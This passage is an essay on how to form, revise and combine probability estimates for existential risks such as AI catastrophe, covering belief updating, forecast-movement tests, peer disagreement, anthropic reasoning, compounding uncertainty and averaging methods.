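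Carlsmith thinks people break the rule because distant events don't feel real. In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future AI model will be "scary smart". She imagines it only vaguely and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. When she sees that the model is scary smart, she is frightened and raises her estimate to 50%. If she had foreseen that reaction and trusted it, her initial estimate would have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. In principle, someone could exploit the inconsistency with a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She would agree in advance to sell it for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart, because she expects it to be worth $20 in that case, but by the time of the sale she would value it at $50.

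### Changes a person may expect

The martingale property restricts only the average of later estimates. It allows someone to predict which way her estimate will move, though people sometimes think it doesn't. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that her estimate will rise. The 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances the 99% chance of a one-point rise.

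Carlsmith takes another example from Katja Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8%. If there isn't one, she will see a sign a mile ahead. She should be 80% sure that no sign will appear and that her estimate will rise to 10%, even though she will probably survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless is in the same position, and should expect to become more worried as it gets closer. But the missing sign only justifies a rise from 8% to 10%, so it couldn't explain a rise to 50%.

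An estimate can even be certain to rise at some moment. In Alan Hájek's story of the Cable Guy, which Pruss (2023) discusses, a repairman is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon, at some time after 8:00 and no later than 16:00. Whenever he comes, there will have been a moment after 8:00 when he hadn't yet come, and at that moment the afternoon was slightly more likely than the morning. For any time fixed in advance, though, the average of the possible later estimates still equals the original one. If every minute is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that he won't have come by 10:00, in which case the probability of the afternoon is two-thirds. If he has come by then, it is zero, so the average is 0.75 × 2/3, or one-half.

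Large revisions can also be ordinary. If an estimate starts at 5% and moves only in small steps until the truth is known, it has an even chance of passing 10% on the way, because otherwise its average would not stay at 5%. Carlsmith's increase from 5% to more than 10% was therefore not very surprising in itself, though he notes that in 2021 he should have given it less than an even chance.

The property also has exceptions. A person who has just read a detailed safety analysis may estimate the risk at 2% and know that in ten years she will have forgotten the details and drifted back to 5%. She has no reason to move to 5% now. Nor should she defer to a later self whom she expects to be irrational, as in Carlsmith's example of a passenger with a phobia of flying. But this exception has to apply equally to calmer and more frightened later selves, and Carlsmith warns against treating the more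 frightened one as wiser and the calmer one as biased.

Another exception arises when the question's time window moves. "Extinction within the next decade" refers to different years each time someone answers, so a person can coherently expect her answer to rise from 1% in 2026 to 3% in 2036. The derivation also assumes that she can list the possible evidence in advance, but her earlier estimate didn't average over arguments she had never thought of.

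Wanting one's estimates to be consistent over time is also a poor reason to keep a bad one. If somebody said 0.1% last year without much thought and now finds that the evidence supports 10%, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the new estimate. He imagines a person pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says 1 in 10⁵⁰ and a second later says 1 in 10⁴⁰. Under the 1/x limit, that change should have had a chance of less than one in a billion, but it shows only that neither number was a considered belief.

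### A test that needs no outcome

The martingale property concerns only a person's own estimates, so it can expose bad revision even when nobody will ever observe the event. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned it into a statistical test. They define movement as the squared difference between two successive estimates, and the uncertainty of an estimate p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

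The proof takes a few lines of algebra. If p is the old estimate and q the new one,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the evidence arrives, p is known and the expected value of q is p. The right-hand side is therefore zero on average, and so is its total over any number of revisions.

If someone's estimate goes from 10% to 40% and back to 10%, its movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Her uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end. Even if she eventually learns the truth, her expected total movement is only her initial uncertainty of 0.09, which is half the movement in this one round trip.

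One round trip doesn't prove her irrational, because the rule holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and wants two heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0 or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, as the rule requires, but she exceeds it half the time without making any mistake. Even under their tighter limit for a single person starting at 10%, we could reject rationality at the usual 5% significance level only if her movement exceeded 1.64, which would take more than nine round trips between 10% and 40%.

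A single path with very little movement proves even less. Someone whose estimate of extinction falls slightly with every safe year may be rational, even though her squared movements add up to almost nothing. The participants in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration who barely changed their estimates did not break the rule by doing so.

Large collections of forecasts are more informative. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 estimates that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved 20% more than the fall in the forecasters' uncertainty justified. The tendency also persisted within individuals. Among people who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

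The other data fit the rule more closely. A baseball website's computer-generated estimates of each team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little, while prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or 1% excluding very small trades. Prices combine many people's opinions, which may cancel some of the excess movement in individual estimates.

Random error in the answers also produces excess movement, because an error in one answer usually disappears from the next. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that error alone could explain the forecasters' result only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for estimates near 50%, which they find implausible. They add that random fluctuation in people's real beliefs is a failure of rationality, so the test should detect it. Much smaller errors would matter for estimates of existential risk. Suppose someone's settled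 view is 10% and each answer carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what Kauk found for a single run of a language model. Each repetition then adds 0.0032 of movement on average. After 28 repetitions, error alone will have produced about 0.09 of movement, the total expected over her lifetime, even though she has learned nothing.

Squared percentage points are a poor measure of changes in very small probabilities. Going from 0.1% to 1% and back is a tenfold change in each direction, yet it produces only 16% of the movement expected over the forecast's lifetime. Augenblick and Rabin describe an equally valid version based on logarithms, in which the same two changes produce 2.6 times the expected movement. Nobody appears to have applied either version to estimates of extinction. LEAP could supply the data if it asked its panel the same question often enough.

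Passing the test does not show that a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who reasoned correctly from a wrong starting probability almost always passed. A well-calibrated forecaster can also fail. If someone forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest piece supports, their estimates will keep swinging back and forth, but the events they call 75% likely may still happen 75% of the time.

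### Correcting a noisy answer

If answers contain random error, high answers are more likely than low ones to err upward, so the settled view behind a high answer is probably somewhat lower. Someone who hears "10%" should therefore adjust it by an amount that depends on how much error the answers contain and on what they expected to hear.

The simple model of noisy answers carries over to log-odds. Let *y* be the stated log-odds, *s* the settled log-odds and *m* a reference value, meaning the reader's best guess at *s* before hearing the answer. Let V be the variance of settled views around *m*, and N the variance of the error. If both follow a normal distribution, the most probable *s* is the one that minimises

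(s − m)²/V + (y − s)²/N

The first term is the penalty for straying from the reference value and the second is the penalty for assuming a large error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = m + w(y − m), where w = V/(V + N)

The weight *w* is the test-retest reliability of the answers, measured in log-odds. If the reference value is 1% and the stated probability is 10%, *m* is −4.60 and *y* is −2.20. If the two variances are equal, *w* is 0.5 and *s* is −3.40, halfway between *m* and *y*, which is a probability of about 3.2%.

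| Reference value | Corrected estimate, reliability 0.9 | Corrected estimate, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 5.2% | 0.33% |

All six results start from the same answer of 10%. With a reliability of 0.5, the choice of reference value changes the result by a factor of more than twenty, so readers can defend the correction only if they can defend the reference value. Without a retest, they also have to guess *w*.

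The correction is right for a reader interpreting a noisy report, such as a stranger's ten-second survey answer. It can also be right for a person reviewing her own quick answer, if she knows she would have answered quite differently on another day. In both cases, the reference value must contain information not already reflected in the answer.

Pulling an estimate towards a reference value is a mistake if the estimate already takes that value into account. Suppose a researcher starts from 1%, or odds of 1:99, because most feared catastrophes never happen. She then finds evidence that she thinks multiplies the odds by 11, after allowing for the chance that she has misjudged it. Her new odds are 11:99, or 10%. If someone then pulls her estimate halfway back to 1% in log-odds because most feared catastrophes never happen, he uses the same fact twice and reduces her factor of 11 to its square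 root, about 3.3. This would be justified if she had taken the 11 at face value and it was as noisy as the adjustment assumes, but not if she had already discounted it. A bare "10%" doesn't show which she did, so anyone who wants to correct it has to ask her how she got it.

### Equally informed people who disagree

A disagreement can reveal an error that a person would never find by repeating her own reasoning. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records at dividing restaurant bills in their heads. This time one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Most people think both should now be much less confident, which philosophers call the conciliatory view. Its defenders argue that before comparing answers, each friend thought the other just as likely to be right, and that the disagreement itself is no evidence that the other made the mistake.

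On the steadfast view, which Thomas Kelly has defended, what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If one friend added the bill correctly and the other slipped, the bill still supports the correct answer, and treating the two answers alike ignores that difference. But the friend who slipped also feels that she added correctly, so the advice to keep her answer is useful only to someone who can tell that she is the one who got it right. The conciliatory view has the awkward consequence that its own supporters ought to become less confident in it, because philosophers disagree about it.

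The existential risk tournament ended much as the steadfast view would recommend, with the two groups still far apart. Experts put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Splitting the difference would have given about 1.1% if they averaged the log-odds, or 1.7% if they averaged the percentages.

Averaging two people's estimates makes sense only when both have the same evidence. Suppose two people both start at 1% and each independently finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, so that each reaches 10%. Once they share their evidence, the odds become 121:99 and both should say 55%. If they had read the same report, 10% would still be right. Two estimates of 10% can therefore justify a combined estimate anywhere from 10% to 55%, and people who exchange only numbers can't tell which estimate is right.

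It is also hard to say who counts as an equal. The philosopher Adam Elga points out that in complicated disputes people usually disagree about many connected questions, so each side has reasons to think the other's judgement poor. Field's two groups of AI researchers, who disagreed about much more than catastrophe, fit this description. But someone who rates her opponents' judgement by how often they agree with her on these questions will always conclude that she is the better judge. She needs a reason to trust her own judgement more that doesn't depend on the dispute, and the tournament's short-run scores gave neither side one. Without such a reason, it is hard to defend leaving her estimate unchanged.

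### Why speculative risks stay at moderate probabilities

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, gives a reason why estimates of some risks might stay near 10% for decades without those risks being especially dangerous. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people expected overpopulation to cause a catastrophe soon. Garfinkel thinks that someone who had just heard their arguments could reasonably have put the chance that overpopulation was a major risk at about 10%. Better evidence later showed that it wasn't. He thinks the collapse of honeybee populations deserved less than 1% from the start, so the 10% figure applies only to the most plausible fears.

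For a risk that starts at 10%, the martingale property implies that conclusive evidence would have a 90% chance of making people less worried. Most such fears will fade once they become easy to study. Fears will stay near 10% if the evidence on them remains ambiguous, and people may wrongly assume that these fears have survived scrutiny.

Suppose 10 of 100 such fears are real dangers and the other 90 are false alarms. If research settles 80% of each kind, two real dangers and 18 false alarms remain, so the probability that any one unsettled fear is real should stay at 10%. The probability should change if one kind is easier to settle. If research exposes 90% of the real dangers but only 80% of the false alarms, one real danger and 18 false alarms remain, and the probability should fall to about 5%. If real dangers are harder to recognise and research exposes only half of them, five remain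 among 23 unsettled fears, and the probability should rise to about 22%.

Garfinkel's argument therefore undermines one reason to be impressed by a 10% estimate for AI, which is that it has lasted while estimates for other dangers fell. It doesn't show that the estimate is too high. Going further requires judging whether a real danger from AI would have become obvious by now, which is another likelihood ratio that nobody can measure.

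### What past survival teaches

Humanity has at least one long record to draw on, the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. If natural causes had posed a constant extinction risk of 7 in 100,000 a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100 million a year, survival would have been almost certain. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one, and even the higher rate amounts to only 0.7% a century.

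Some researchers think this reasoning is flawed because nobody could have observed anything else. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. In its main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. There is therefore a 50% chance that a period has no eruption and a 5% chance that it has one humanity survives. Among the periods humanity survives, only 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, include an eruption, so the true rate is 5.5 times the observed one.

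Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out survival itself as evidence. Suppose survivors look back on eleven periods, find one eruption, and compare an eruption rate of one in two periods with a rate of one in eleven.

| Evidence | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | One in eleven, by 281 to 1 |
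| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | One in two, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | One in eleven, by 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument is mainly about the middle row. Thomas shows that if the record is long enough, the two effects together always support a rate close to the observed one. Once the survivors know how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal is evidence about how deadly eruptions are, but it provides no further evidence about how often they occur.

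Thomas argues that humanity's survival is equally good evidence about volcanoes whoever observes it. Imagine a Martian, Jill, whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She can clearly treat humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, can know the same history. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect what they conclude about volcanoes.

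People often compare the anthropic shadow to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Such a net catches only big fish, so the catch is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas answers that what we can infer depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, people had to discover that humans exist 200,000 years into the species' history, and this is evidence of a low risk.

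The dispute remains partly open because Thomas relies on a contested rule about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and he expects this step to be controversial. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow against three common objections and concludes that Earth's climate may be far more fragile than its long history suggests, so that even a small human influence could trigger runaway warming.

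That conclusion could be true even if Thomas is right about the evidence. Suppose only one planet in a million has a stable climate, and an unstable one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying habitable long enough for observers to evolve. Among a billion planets, about 1,000 stable ones and a million unstable ones would end up with observers. A stable planet is 1,000 times as likely to produce observers, but stable planets are so rare that almost all observers would still live on unstable ones. The disagreement is then about how common stable planets are, which is a question for climate science.

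The dispute matters much less for recent dangers. The 81 years since 1945 without extinction favour an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one if survival counts as ordinary evidence, and not at all if it doesn't count. For AI systems more capable than any built so far, there is no record of survival, so the dispute doesn't apply.

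## Does uncertainty about a probability change the probability?

A person can apply all of these rules and still doubt the estimate she ends up with. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe this century has a 20% chance if advanced AI is hard to control and a 1% chance if it is easy, and she considers the two equally likely. Her probability is the average,

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

That number already accounts for her doubt, so she has no reason to lower it for being unsure or to raise it to be on the safe side.

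Imagine two lotteries. In the first, someone flips a fair coin to choose between an urn with 1 red ball in 100 and an urn with 20 red balls in 100, then draws a ball from the chosen urn. In the second, someone draws from a single urn with 21 red balls in 200. Red has a 10.5% chance in both, so a ticket that pays $100 for red is worth an average of $10.50. A forecaster predicting either draw under a proper scoring rule would also get the best expected score by answering 10.5%.

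In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage considered whether people who feel unsure of their probabilities should assign probabilities to those probabilities. He objected that they could then average the second-order probabilities into an ordinary one, which is the kind of number they had wanted to avoid. He also saw no natural place to stop, since they could be unsure of the second-order probabilities too.

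Savage's argument settles what a single bet is worth, but not how the estimate should change when new evidence arrives or what the estimate implies about the next thousand years.

### How easily the estimate moves

Suppose two analysts both put the chance that a new AI model breaks out of its test environment at 10%. One has almost no evidence, and the other has studied a long record of similar tests. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, which has parameters *a* and *b* and mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each breakout adds one to *a*, and each model that stays contained adds one to *b*.

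The first analyst's uncertainty might be Beta(1, 9), as if she had seen one breakout in ten tests. The second analyst's might be Beta(100, 900), as if he had seen 100 breakouts in 1,000 tests. She is 90% confident that the rate is between about 0.6% and 28%, while he is 90% confident that it is between about 8.5% and 11.6%.

| What happens next | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(100, 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
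| One breakout | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| One model stays contained | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Ten models in a row stay contained | 5.0% | 9.9% |

A single breakout nearly doubles her estimate and barely changes his. In the 1970s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms called the stability of an estimate like his "resiliency". Both analysts still satisfy the martingale property, which means that the expected value of their next estimate equals their current one. Her estimate, for example, has a 10% chance of rising to 18.2% and a 90% chance of falling to 9.1%, which averages to 10%.

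A wide spread makes an estimate easy to change only if someone can observe relevant evidence. Nobody will update on a series of extinctions, so the example has to use a smaller event that can happen repeatedly. The person with the 10.5% estimate would move almost to 20% or 1% if she found out how hard AI is to control. Without evidence about that, her estimate will stay at 10.5%, as stable as one based on a thousand cases.

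### Risks that continue for centuries

A risk of 10% per century, the same in every century, leaves a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of surviving ten centuries. Now suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20% per century, and nobody knows which. The average is still 10%, but the chance of surviving ten centuries is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 55%

| Centuries | Survival at a known 10% | Survival if the risk is 0% or 20% |
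|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% |

The two columns start together because only the average risk matters over a single century. They separate later because the chance of survival can't fall below zero. Raising the risk from 10% to 20% reduces the chance of surviving ten centuries by 24 percentage points, while lowering it from 10% to 0% increases that chance by 65 points. Surviving would also be evidence that the risk is low. After ten safe centuries, the odds that the risk is zero would be about nine to one, and the estimated risk for the eleventh century would have fallen to 1.9%.

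The improvement depends on the risk being the same in every century. If a new coin toss set the risk at 0% or 20% each century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 35% again. The improvement also depends on how low the risk might be. If the risk is fixed but equally likely to be 5% or 15% per century, the chance of survival rises only to 40%. Multiplying an uncertain estimate out over many centuries will therefore usually give too pessimistic a result, but the size of the error depends on the probability assigned to very low rates, which is hard to judge.

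Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, imagines an institution whose chance of failing each year one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The average is 5.05%, which suggests the institution will last about 20 years. But if one of the experts is right, its expected life is either 10 years or 1,000 years, and the average of those is 505 years. For the chance that it fails in the next year, 5.05% is still the right estimate.

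### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate a risk so small that a mistake in the calculation is likelier than the disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

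P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

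An error rate of one in a thousand is not high for scientific work. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They say an argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, because the model built from the theory is inadequate, or because the calculation contains an error. Even calculation errors are common. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1 to 2% of doses are wrong, although the people writing the charts know that a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones.

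Particle colliders provide the best-known case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same two chances of 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would be one in a million whether Mangano had said 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

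Ord and his co-authors chose both inputs to the one in a million figure for illustration, so it shouldn't be taken as a good estimate of the collider's risk. The second input, the chance of a disaster if the physicists' argument fails, is especially hard to judge. A disaster would still need new particles that behave in just the wrong way. Someone who put that chance at one in a billion would get a total risk of one in a trillion.

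For most estimates, doubt about the argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, allowing for error will almost always raise it, because nearly any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate of 99.9999%. Every argument might be flawed, but Ord and his co-authors don't think this makes the problem hopeless. If two independent arguments reach the same conclusion and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk drops to about two in a billion.

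Some survey answers are low enough for the possibility of error to matter. The graduates who answered in the 1-in-X format gave a median of 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. If one of them thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that she had misunderstood the danger, and a 1% risk of extinction if she had, her answer would have to rise to about 1 in 100,000. But the possibility of error doesn't justify answers like Ed's 5% for a Yellowstone eruption. To reach 5%, he would need, for example, a 50% chance that volcanologists are badly wrong and a 10% chance of an eruption if they are.

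A small chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed has almost no effect if the estimate is moderate. Ord and his co-authors say it might change 10% to 10.001%. But the chains of argument behind estimates for AI are much less reliable than a physics calculation, so correcting for possible flaws can change those estimates a lot, in either direction. In Sempere's illustration, allowing a 40% chance that the concepts were unsound lowered the estimate from 35% to 23%.

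### Uncertain inputs in a long product

Many estimates of existential risk, including Carlsmith's, multiply several uncertain numbers. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed how misleading this can be in astronomy. The Fermi paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations should be common, yet nobody has found one. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for factors such as the share of planets that develop life.

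Sandberg and his co-authors begin with a toy model. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, multiplies them and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases.

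The average number of civilisations is still 100. A few draws with very large numbers raise the average well above the median, which is only about nine. Drawing each factor from the published estimates produced a similar pattern. The average was 53 million civilisations, yet 30% of the draws gave fewer than one.

A health economist who writes under the name Froolow applied this method to AI. Froolow asked 42 people interested in existential risk for probabilities like those in Carlsmith's argument, assuming that advanced AI is invented. Froolow then picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying one typical answer for each step.

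This looks like a demonstration that uncertainty lowers the risk by a factor of more than ten. It isn't one, because the question about AI differs from the one about civilisations. An empty galaxy depends on the whole distribution of possible numbers, and the average hides it. In Carlsmith's argument the product is itself the probability of a single event, so the averaging argument applies. If the inputs are independent,

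mean of the product = product of the means

and widening the uncertainty around each input leaves the overall probability unchanged as long as its mean stays the same. Carlsmith's 5.1% would stand however unsure he was of the six numbers, provided that they were means and that his errors in them were unrelated.

Froolow's data confirm this. Most of the difference between the results comes from the type of average.

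| How the 42 people's answers are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Random mixtures of answers, arithmetic mean of the products | 9.7% |
| Random mixtures of answers, geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied, geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |

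The second and third rows agree, as the formula requires. The 1.6% comes from summarising the same products with a different average. If we take the simulated products at face value, 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe, because about 5% of the products were 50% or higher, and those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability. Froolow cared more about the spread than the headline figure, and concluded that funders should try to find out whether the risk is very low or very high. That advice doesn't depend on which average they prefer.

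Mixing different people's answers also removes any connection between one person's answers to different steps. One commenter on Froolow's essay imagined a person who gives 10% for each of six steps, which multiplies to one in a million, and another who gives 99% for each, which multiplies to 94%. If one of the two is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.6%, because most mixtures contain several of the low answers. The survey showed a similar but smaller effect, with a mean of 17.3% when each person's answers were kept together and 9.7% for the mixtures, although missing answers may explain part of the gap.

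The headline estimate can also change depending on whether the inputs are medians or means. Suppose a step is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Its median is 1%, but its mean is 3.7%. Multiplying the medians of two such steps gives 0.01%, while multiplying the means gives 0.14%, about 14 times as much. For a step equally likely to be 50%, 90% or 95%, the median is 90% and the mean is 78%, so using the median overstates the risk. People who give a single "best guess" rarely say whether it is a median or a mean.

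### Which average to use

The average of 1% and 20% is 10.5% if it is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The alternative is to convert the probabilities to odds, take the geometric mean and convert back:

√(1/99 × 20/80) = 0.050, which is a probability of 4.8%

This is the same as averaging the log-odds. When Robins combined his own estimate with the superforecasters', one method gave 17.4% and the other 4.9%.

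The arithmetic mean is correct for one person who is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. This follows from the rules of probability, as the urns show, and $4.80 is too low a price for the $100 ticket. *Average probabilities, not log odds* extends this to outside opinions. Someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If she thinks one of them has the right number but doesn't know which, she should say 5.5%, not the 3.2% that comes from averaging the log-odds.

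Each forecaster may know something the others don't, so people who combine forecasts don't usually assume that one is right and ignore the rest. The geometric mean has done better than the arithmetic mean in tests on such forecasts. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and a version that moved the result further from 50% did better still. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean had a Brier score about 6% lower than the arithmetic mean's (lower is better).

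These results may depend more on the forecasters than on the formulas. Averaging log-odds gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities, so it will do better whenever a crowd is too cautious. This crowd seems to have been, since moving its forecasts further from 50% improved them. Crowds may not be too cautious about extinction. If most people overstate tiny probabilities, moving their average closer to zero would help for a different reason, but no test has covered such questions.

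The geometric mean of odds also has a theoretical advantage, because it gives the same result whether people combine their estimates before or after updating on evidence they interpret the same way. Suppose two people at 1% and 20% agree that a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by three, which raises their estimates to 2.9% and 42.9%. The geometric mean gives 13.1% in either order. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 26.0% if they combine before the update and 22.9% if they combine after it.

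Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the second person should get more weight after the evidence appears, because it was more likely on that person's view. If the evidence had a 30% chance of appearing given a catastrophe and a 10% chance otherwise, the first person gave it a 10.2% chance of appearing and the second gave it 14%. Adjusting their weights in that proportion raises the average from 22.9% to 26.0%, which removes the inconsistency.

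Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden linked the choice of average to the choice of scoring rule. If someone would otherwise copy one of two estimates, 1% or 20%, at random, she can improve her expected score by answering with an average. Under the Brier score, calculated as 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, the arithmetic mean of 10.5% improves it by 0.018 whether or not the event happens. No other answer guarantees as much. Under the logarithmic rule, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 4.8%, has the best guarantee, an improvement of 0.068 in both cases. This mean and the logarithmic rule are both sensitive to small probabilities. Averaging 10% with 0.1% this way gives 1.0%, and averaging 10% with 0.01% gives 0.33%, while the arithmetic mean is about 5% for both pairs.

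The geometric mean's sensitivity to low estimates is useful when a low forecaster knows something the others don't, but it also lets one careless answer distort the result. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. In the 2023 survey, at least one in twenty of the AI researchers answered 0% or a number that rounds to it. The arithmetic mean of the survey's answers is 16.2%, but the geometric mean is zero unless someone first replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. The result would then depend mainly on whether the replacement was 0.1% or one in a million.

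Sometimes no average of the estimates is right. In another of Ord's examples, a dealer gives one card each to three players from a pack containing only a jack, a queen and a king. The first two players look at their own cards and privately estimate the chance that the third has the king. Both answer 50%. Either would have answered 0% if they held the king, so a listener who knows how they made their estimates can work out that the chance is 100%. Every method of averaging gives 50%.

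### A single number or a range

The averaging argument depends on the weights given to each hypothesis. The 10.5% came from treating "hard to control" and "easy to control" as equally likely, but a person may have picked equal weights only because she had no reason to favour either. Giving "hard to control" a weight of 30% would have produced 6.7%, and a weight of 70% would have produced 14.3%. Some philosophers think she should then hold an imprecise probability, such as the range from 6.7% to 14.3%, rather than a single number.

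In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), James Joyce argues that uncertainty can call for a range of probabilities instead of a single number. He imagines an urn of coins that are black on one side and grey on the other. Each coin could have any bias, and nobody knows how common each bias is. Someone draws a coin and asks how likely it is to land black. The obvious answer is 50%, but a person who reaches it by treating every bias as equally likely must also believe that the chance of fewer than 17 blacks in 100 tosses of the coin is exactly 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that ignorance can justify such a specific belief.

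On his view, her belief is better represented by a set of probability functions, each compatible with what she knows. For a fair coin, every function in the set gives 50%, but for a coin from the urn the functions disagree. A single number of 50% would hide that difference, although a second-order distribution would show it.

Elga replies in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) with two bets, offered one immediately after the other, on the same claim, for example that two countries will go to war by 2030.

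| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so a person who cares only about the money and knows that both offers are coming shouldn't refuse both. If she assigns war a single probability, she will always want at least one of them, because Bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%. Suppose instead that her probability is the range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from +$12.50 to −$5, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. If her range allows her to refuse any bet whose expected value might be negative, she can refuse A, then B, and miss a guaranteed $5. Elga argues that no plausible rule for acting on ranges both prevents this and keeps the ranges meaningful.

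One reply is that she should judge the two choices together as a plan. Every probability in her range favours taking both bets over refusing both, so she can rule out refusing both. Elga answers that once she has refused A, bet B offers her exactly what it would offer someone who had never heard of A, so it would be odd if she had to accept B while that person could refuse it.

Susanna Rinard says that when the probability functions in the set give different verdicts on a bet, it is indeterminate whether refusing it is permissible. On her view, refusing both bets is definitely impermissible, because it is a mistake according to every function. Sarah Moss instead allows people to refuse both bets if they change their minds in between, acting on one probability in the range for the first bet and another for the second. Critics of ranges can object that changing one's mind without new evidence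 looks like the instability that researchers regard as a fault in survey answers.

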